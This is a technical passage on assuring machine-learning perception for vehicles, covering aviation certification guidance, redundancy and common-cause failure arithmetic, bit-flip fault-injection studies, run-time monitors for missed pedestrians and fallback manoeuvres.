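The formal check is the weakest part. EASA notes in the same paper that formal methods for robustness appear limited to local evaluations, which cover only the neighbourhood of individual inputs. This matches the results for quantised networks, where proofs for full-size detectors are infeasible, so most of the evidence for such a detector would have to come from tests.

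A tolerance on confidence alone would not limit how long the embedded network can miss a pedestrian. Suppose the trained network reports a pedestrian with a confidence of 0.51 in ten consecutive frames, which span one second. The detection threshold is 0.5 and the permitted difference is 0.02. If the embedded network returns 0.49 each time, it stays within the tolerance but misses the pedestrian for the full second. A tracker that keeps undetected objects for only nine frames would drop the person. The applicant would need a second tolerance for how much longer detection gaps may become.

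EASA also asks for performance tests that cover all pairs of operating parameters. Hawkins's stop-sign example has 1,728 combinations of rain, fog, glare and three other conditions, but only 183 different pairs of values. Testing pairs is far more manageable, but it can miss a failure that occurs only when darkness, rain and glare coincide.

Undervolting would be harder to fit into this process because its errors differ between chips. The ED-324 committee treats the supporting hardware as subject to random failures, while EASA says that graphics processors and other AI accelerators need their own guidance.

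### What transfers to cars

The checks on the embedded model are the easiest to apply to cars, since they don't depend on the route or the operator. A car manufacturer could set tolerances before quantising a network, then repeat the whole test set on the car's chip. Hawkins' road example doesn't include this comparison. EASA's demand to check that redundant components have uncorrelated errors is equally relevant to a car with several sensors.

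The restrictions that make machine learning acceptable in aircraft are harder to apply on the road. The landing system detects one kind of object, in good weather, with a trained pilot who can see the same runway. A robotaxi has to recognise many kinds of road user on crowded streets, and no one on board is responsible for noticing its mistakes.

Trains also follow fixed routes, but they need much more warning than cars. At 160 km/h and a deceleration of 1 metre per second squared, a train takes almost a kilometre to stop. With the camera from the stop-sign calculation, a person 1.7 metres tall would be about three pixels high at that distance. A car braking from 50 km/h needs about 12 metres, so its detector can work at much shorter range. But if someone steps out from behind a van, the car has only a second or two to react, and railway-style fences and signals can't protect that person.

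The same failure rate produces more failures in a larger fleet. If 1,000 aircraft each fly 3,000 hours a year, a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour means about one failure every 333 years. For a million cars that are each driven an hour a day, it means one about every 2.7 years. Cars carry fewer people than aircraft, so society may tolerate more failures per hour, but even a rare error will happen somewhere if the car model is common.

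Aircraft also change more slowly than cars, and a system that stays the same for years can build up a long service record. Authorities classify each design change as major or minor, and EASA expects to need new guidance on how to do this for AI components. Car manufacturers update their software far more often, so under the aviation process they would have to repeat the comparison between the trained and embedded models for every new version of the network.

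## What can the vehicle do when perception fails while driving?

When perception fails, a vehicle can rely on a second perception channel, repeat the calculation, switch to exact arithmetic, or slow down and stop. Most of these responses work only if the vehicle has a sign that something is wrong, and it has none when the network misses a pedestrian. A second channel can help without such a sign, but only if it detects the pedestrian.

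### Two channels with a shared weakness

*Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) argues for two separate sensing channels, each able to guide the car safely while the other is unavailable. It points out that sensors with overlapping fields of view are redundant but not independent.

Suppose each channel fails once in 10,000 hours, and the car is in danger if both fail in the same hour. If the failures are independent, this happens once in 100 million hours (10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁸ per hour). Now suppose that 1% of each channel's failures have a cause that disables both, such as dense fog or a shared power supply. The rate of joint failures is then

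0.01 × 10⁻⁴ + (0.99 × 10⁻⁴)² ≈ 1.01 × 10⁻⁶ per hour

The two channels together are still about 100 times more reliable than one, but 100 times less reliable than in the first calculation. Reliability engineers call the fraction of failures that the channels share the beta factor.

| Share of failures with a common cause | Both channels fail about once in |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100 million hours |
| 0.01% | 50 million hours |
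| 0.1% | 9 million hours |
| 1% | 1 million hours |
| 10% | 100,000 hours |

A third channel with the same weakness would not reduce the shared failures. The calculation also treats any two failures in the same hour as simultaneous, which is more reasonable for a broken sensor than for a missed pedestrian. If each failure lasted only a second, independent failures would overlap about once in 180 billion hours, and almost every joint failure would have a common cause.

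Werling and colleagues warn that the dependence between channels is hard to estimate because failures are rare. In this example, engineers would need about 300 failures of one channel, none of them shared, to show with 95% confidence that the beta factor is below 1%. Collecting them would take three million hours. If engineers know a possible common cause, such as fog, they can instead estimate the failure rates separately for data with and without it.

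Assuming that channels fail independently greatly reduces the testing needed. Confirming a rate of 10⁻⁸ directly would take 300 million hours without a joint failure, while with independent channels, about 37,000 hours without a failure of either would be enough. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021) examines this assumption for two neural networks and stresses that multiplying their failure probabilities is valid only if the failures are independent.

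*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) makes the weaker assumption that two sensors fail together at most c times as often as they would if their failures were independent. With a beta factor of 1%, c would be about 100. The paper acknowledges that fog, heavy rain and snow affect both camera and lidar, but considers the assumption reasonable.

Sensors can also fail together for less obvious reasons than fog. *Causal Bayesian Networks for Data-driven Safety Analysis of Complex Systems* (2025) describes two redundant sensors with different weaknesses. One works poorly with small or hidden objects, and the other with distant objects or in dense traffic. Distant objects look small, and dense traffic hides pedestrians, so both sensors may perform poorly in the same scene. A fault tree treats these conditions as independent, but a causal Bayesian network, which represents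 causes and effects as a diagram with probabilities, can include the links between them.

A second channel also adds false detections. If either channel can trigger the brakes and each triggers them unnecessarily once in 1,000 hours, the car brakes unnecessarily about once in 500 hours.

### Do two networks or two chips count as independent?

Whether two channels are independent depends on the type of failure.

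| Arrangement | What the second copy helps against | What can still defeat both |
|---|---|---|
| The same network on two chips | A broken chip, radiation, timing errors specific to one chip | Every miss caused by the weights, by rounding or by the multiplier's design |
| Two networks on one approximate chip | Some weaknesses of either network | Low voltage, heat, memory faults, and scenes that the multiplier handles badly |
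| Different networks, sensors and chips | Most of the above | Hidden pedestrians, severe weather, gaps in shared training data |

Two identical networks that receive the same image will miss the same pedestrian, so their beta factor for missed detections is close to 100%. Using two different networks on one chip is better, but their failures are still not independent, because a multiplier that loses weak signals could make both miss a dark figure on a dark road.

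Werling and colleagues suggest using different types of sensors, with networks trained on independent datasets. For approximate hardware, running one channel on exact arithmetic would also make sense, although this gives up part of the energy saving. Engineers can replay recorded drives to check whether the channels fail independently. If they do, and each channel loses 1% of road users, both should lose the same one in 1 of 10,000 encounters. If engineers find 30 such cases in 10,000 encounters, the channels fail together 30 times as often as they would if their failures were independent.

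### Computing everything twice

Another form of redundancy runs the same calculation on two circuits and compares the results. It detects errors that differ between the circuits, such as a bit flipped by radiation, but not the fixed errors of an approximate multiplier, because both circuits return the same wrong product.

*Safe-NEureka* (Tedeschi, Ghionda and colleagues, 2026) describes an accelerator, designed for satellites, that can switch between duplicated and fast computation. Satellites encounter much more radiation than cars and use one small computer to avoid collisions and analyse images of the Earth.

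The accelerator has 16 processing elements in two halves. In fast mode, each half works on a different part of the image. In redundancy mode, both halves do the same work, but the second half runs one clock cycle behind the first so that a brief disturbance doesn't affect the same step in both. A checker compares the results before they reach memory, and the accelerator repeats that block if they differ.

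Tedeschi and colleagues injected 100,000 random faults per test into a simulation of the circuit. Without protection, 6.5% to 7.6% of the faults produced a wrong result. Redundancy mode reduced this to about 0.2%, a drop of roughly 96%. Compared with the unprotected accelerator, redundancy mode lowers throughput by 48% and uses 88% to 123% more energy, depending on the type of layer. Fast mode lowers throughput by only about 5% on a typical layer.

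Repeating a small block takes less than a microsecond, and the accelerator keeps nearly its full speed at up to 100,000 faults a second. It might therefore cope with occasional timing errors from undervolting, but Tedeschi and colleagues didn't test this. If one half has a slow circuit path that fails every time, repeating the block doesn't help, and the accelerator would need a limit on attempts. The two halves also have the same design and voltage, so some calculations could fail in both and give the same wrong result.

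A corrupted weight would go unnoticed too, because both halves receive the same weights. The accelerator relies on error-correcting codes in memory to prevent this. Running in redundancy mode all the time would use more energy than approximation typically saves, so a car would have to reserve it for the most important calculations.

### Which bit flips become driving hazards?

Most random bit flips have no effect on driving. Jha, Banerjee and colleagues (2019) tested this in *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles*, using simulated cars controlled by software from NVIDIA and Baidu. They injected 2,400 random faults into the graphics processor that ran NVIDIA's software. About 1.9% changed the driving commands without warning, and 7.35% made the software crash or freeze, but none led to a dangerous situation. New sensor data soon replaced the wrong values, filters smoothed out sudden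 changes, and at most moments the car had enough room to recover.

To find the exceptions, Jha and colleagues built a Bayesian network that predicts how a wrong value in the software would change the car's motion. They searched for moments when the car had enough room to stop but a fault would take that room away. Trying all 98,400 possible faults in one driving scenario would have taken 615 days. Their method found 561 critical faults across the test scenarios in less than four hours, and 460 of them caused hazards when simulated.

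These faults occurred in only 68 of 7,200 scenes. The software was vulnerable, for example, when it first registered a pedestrian, because a fault could then remove the person from its model of the scene. The injected faults replaced whole outputs, such as the throttle command or an object's class, with extreme or wrong values, so they show where the system is vulnerable but not how often a single bit flip would cause such an error.

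NVIDIA's software was less vulnerable than Baidu's to the removal of an obstacle, partly because it had a separate network that detected free road. This network provided redundancy without a second copy of the object detector, since it could detect that the road was blocked even if the object detector had missed the obstacle.

In *Analysis of Single Event Induced Bit Faults*, Jonckers, Vinck and colleagues (2025) flipped bits in a simulated 8-bit accelerator running small image classifiers to see which bits matter most. Flips in the 32-bit registers that hold running sums were the most harmful, changing the predicted class in up to 30% of cases. Flips in most 8-bit registers had almost no effect. A larger register can hold a much larger error, and a running sum stays exposed for longer. The most harmful timing errors from undervolting also affect the high bits of these sums, so designers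 should protect those bits first.

The result also depended on the network. For handwritten digits, the highest rate was about 25% with a simple network and 2.5% with a more redundant one.

Errors in weights are more dangerous because they persist from frame to frame. In *Spatiotemporal-Aware Bit-Flip Injection on DNN-based Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, in a simulator. They ranked the network's weights by their influence on the predicted path, then searched the top 100 for the bits that would change that path most. They flipped two of these bits when the car was already vulnerable, for example because it was close to the vehicle ahead.

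| | Two random flips | Two selected flips |
|---|---|---|
| Following distance too short | 0.5% | 42% |
| Lane departure | 1% | 76% |
| Collision | 0% | 85.5% |

Random bit flips did not change the lane departure rate. The selected pairs of flips represent a worst case or a deliberate attack, because radiation would very rarely hit one of those pairs out of the 53 billion possible.

Most of the harmful flips were in the sign or exponent of floating-point weights. If the highest exponent bit of the weight 0.635 flips, the weight becomes about 2 × 10³⁸. An 8-bit integer has no exponent, so with the scale of 0.005 from the earlier rounding example, a single flip can change a weight by at most 0.64. Quantisation may therefore make a network more resistant to memory errors, even though it adds rounding errors.

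In *FaultGene*, Yuan and Kurdahi (2026) compared the effects of bit flips in different parts of the driving software, which ran on a real embedded computer connected to a simulator. Flips in perception did the least damage and flips in control did the most, because control acts directly on the steering and brakes. This supports using approximate hardware for perception rather than control. But a few random flips are a poor model for a fixed multiplier error, which can affect every frame that shows the same pedestrian.

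### Monitors that predict missed people

A run-time monitor is a program that checks during driving whether the perception network's output is trustworthy. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) presents one that predicts whether a detector has missed a person. The monitor combines the detector's internal values with those of DINO, a general-purpose image network, and converts them into two lists of 64 numbers each. Zimmermann and colleagues trained it to make the lists similar when the detector has found everyone and different when the detector has missed someone. If the lists differ too much, the monitor rejects the image.

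On everyday photographs, the detector found 64.3% of people overall and 84.5% in the images that the monitor accepted. The monitor wrongly rejected 5% of the images in which the detector had found everyone.

Recall rises because the monitor sets aside difficult images, not because it finds any of the people the detector missed. Even in the accepted images, the detector still missed 15.5% of people. In rain, snow or fog, where a car would particularly need the monitor, recall rose only from 66.1% to 71.4%, a much smaller gain than on everyday photographs.

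The monitor also has to run a second large network, which takes time. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest checking only some of the frames in a video, but they haven't measured the delay. On approximate hardware, engineers would have to retune the monitor because the approximation changes the detector's internal values. Approximation can also degrade the monitor itself, as it did with the 4-bit video monitor that missed nearly nine out of ten hazards.

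Salvi and colleagues instead used a monitor based on fuzzy rules, which assign a situation to categories by degree rather than with a strict yes or no. Its inputs are the weather, road type, time of day, brightness, contrast and blur. The monitor learned ten typical situations from driving images, and whether the detector was reliable in each. Engineers can read the rules and exclude unreliable situations, such as certain poorly lit city streets at night, from the operational design domain.

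The monitor was much less useful as an alarm during driving. Salvi and colleagues tested it on roughly 2,300 images from the remaining conditions and counted how often it detected a miss that could cause a collision with a stopped car.

| Monitor | Images with a hazardous miss detected | Images with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Fuzzy rules | 0% | 3.2% |
| Random alarms | 0.15% | 43% |
| Neural network | 0.48% | 77% |

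The fuzzy monitor raised few false alarms but detected none of the about 11 hazardous misses. According to the abstract, it increased safety more than the other monitors while keeping the system available, but in these results it did not increase safety for hazardous misses. Salvi and colleagues explain that little improvement was possible after they had excluded the unreliable conditions. The neural network detected most of the hazardous misses, but only by raising an alarm for most images.

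### What happens to a rejected frame?

The simplest response to a rejected frame is to discard it and let the tracker predict where known objects have moved, but this can make things worse. If the detector found four pedestrians and missed a fifth, discarding the frame removes four correct detections. It is safer to keep them and treat the rejection as a warning that the detector may have missed someone.

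*FaultGene* includes results on how driving suffers when camera frames are lost. The table shows how often a simulated car completed its task with cameras that delivered ten frames a second.

| Frames lost | Following a vehicle | Sharp turn | Overtaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99.6% | 100% | 97.1% |
| 2% | 99.6% | 99.6% | 87.5% |
| 5% | 97.9% | 96.3% | 73.8% |
| 10% | 94.2% | 88.8% | 54.6% |

Following a vehicle remained fairly reliable, but overtaking failed almost half the time when 10% of frames were lost. A car could therefore postpone difficult manoeuvres such as overtaking after the first few rejections.

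The timing of false rejections matters as much as their number. If a monitor wrongly rejects 5% of frames at ten frames a second, it makes 1,800 false rejections an hour. If these are independent, a tracker that retains objects for nine frames can easily keep track of objects through them. But consecutive frames look alike, so if the monitor rejects one, it will probably reject the next. If the chance of this is 90%, the 1,800 rejections form about 180 runs with an average length of one second. About 77 of these runs last nine frames or more, which is long enough for the tracker to drop an object if the car discards the rejected frames.

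A sensible policy would therefore respond in stages. The car could use its tracker and other sensors after a single rejection, slow down after several in a row, and begin to stop if the rejections continue. Engineers would have to use video to choose how many rejections trigger each stage, because a false-positive rate measured on separate photographs doesn't show how many false positives occur in a row.

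### Switching to exact arithmetic

If an approximation causes the misses, the car could switch to exact arithmetic in demanding scenes. In the multiplier designed by Jaswal and colleagues, software sets the level of approximation by writing to a control register, without interrupting the processor's work. It can set different levels for the high and low parts of a 32-bit multiplication. The change takes far less time than the interval between two camera frames.

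Other hardware takes longer to change modes. Safe-NEureka can do so only when idle, so it must first finish its current job. An undervolted chip has to wait until its supply voltage has risen and settled.

Deciding when to switch to exact arithmetic is harder. The car could switch when the network's confidence is low, when the tracker loses an object, or when many pedestrians are nearby. But these signals all come from perception, so a pedestrian the approximate network never detected triggers none of them.

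Triggers are safer when they don't depend on the camera network. A map can indicate crossings and schools, a light sensor can detect darkness, and the car can always measure its own speed. None of these would reveal a pedestrian in an unexpected place, such as the woman crossing between junctions in Tempe.

The car could also run exact arithmetic at fixed intervals, such as on every ninth frame. The tracker can bridge the eight approximate frames in between. If approximation saves 40% of the energy per frame, the average saving falls only to about 36%. A pedestrian whom only the exact network detects would be detected about once a second. This might be too late if someone steps out suddenly, and many trackers need more than one detection before they accept a new object. It is unclear whether anyone has tested this in a vehicle.

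Even with a good trigger, switching to exact arithmetic doesn't help detect a pedestrian whom the exact baseline also misses. The power supply and cooling must also support exact mode for as long as the scene requires, possibly an hour of city traffic. Switching therefore reduces average energy use more than it reduces the size of the cooling system.

### Slowing, stopping and calling for help

If the car can't restore reliable perception, it needs a fallback action. Zimmermann and colleagues mention asking a human operator for help or performing a minimal-risk manoeuvre, which usually means stopping in the safest place the car can reach.

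People are a weak fallback for sudden failures. Nascimento and colleagues note that human intervention is often delayed and that people's attention declines when they supervise a machine. A remote operator may be able to guide a stationary car around an obstacle, but probably can't react in time to a pedestrian the car failed to detect.

Slowing down is often the best first step. With hard braking, a car needs 4.3 metres to stop from 30 km/h, compared with about 12 metres from 50 km/h. A slower car also travels less far during each missed frame. On a motorway, however, a car much slower than the surrounding traffic creates a new danger.

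A car braking gently from 50 km/h, at 2 metres per second squared, travels another 48 metres in the seven seconds it takes to stop. During that time, it still depends on the perception that has just become unreliable. Harder braking shortens the distance but increases the risk of a rear-end collision. Stopping in the lane can block other vehicles, while pulling over requires the car to check that the lane beside it is free.

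These risks limit how often a monitor may trigger a stop. If one in 100,000 stops on a motorway led to a severe accident, a car with a limit of one severe accident per million hours could stop at most once every ten hours, even if nothing else caused severe accidents. A monitor that raised several false alarms an hour could therefore make the car less safe overall.

How much better perception has to be also depends on how well the car copes when perception fails. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (2025) assumes in some experiments that the driving policy, including the safety monitors, fails in 1 in 1,000 cases after a perception failure and in 1 in 1,000,000 after a timely, correct detection. With these values, perception failures cause most accidents only if they occur in more than about 1 in 1,000 encounters with a hazard. If the policy instead failed in 1 in 10 cases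 after a perception failure, that threshold would drop to about 1 in 100,000 encounters.

The fallback must also keep working when the main computer fails. In Jha and colleagues' tests, random faults crashed or froze the software much more often than they silently changed its driving commands. A separate controller with its own power supply and exact arithmetic could still stop the car. It would need at least a simple sensor of its own, such as a radar, to stop in time behind the vehicle ahead.
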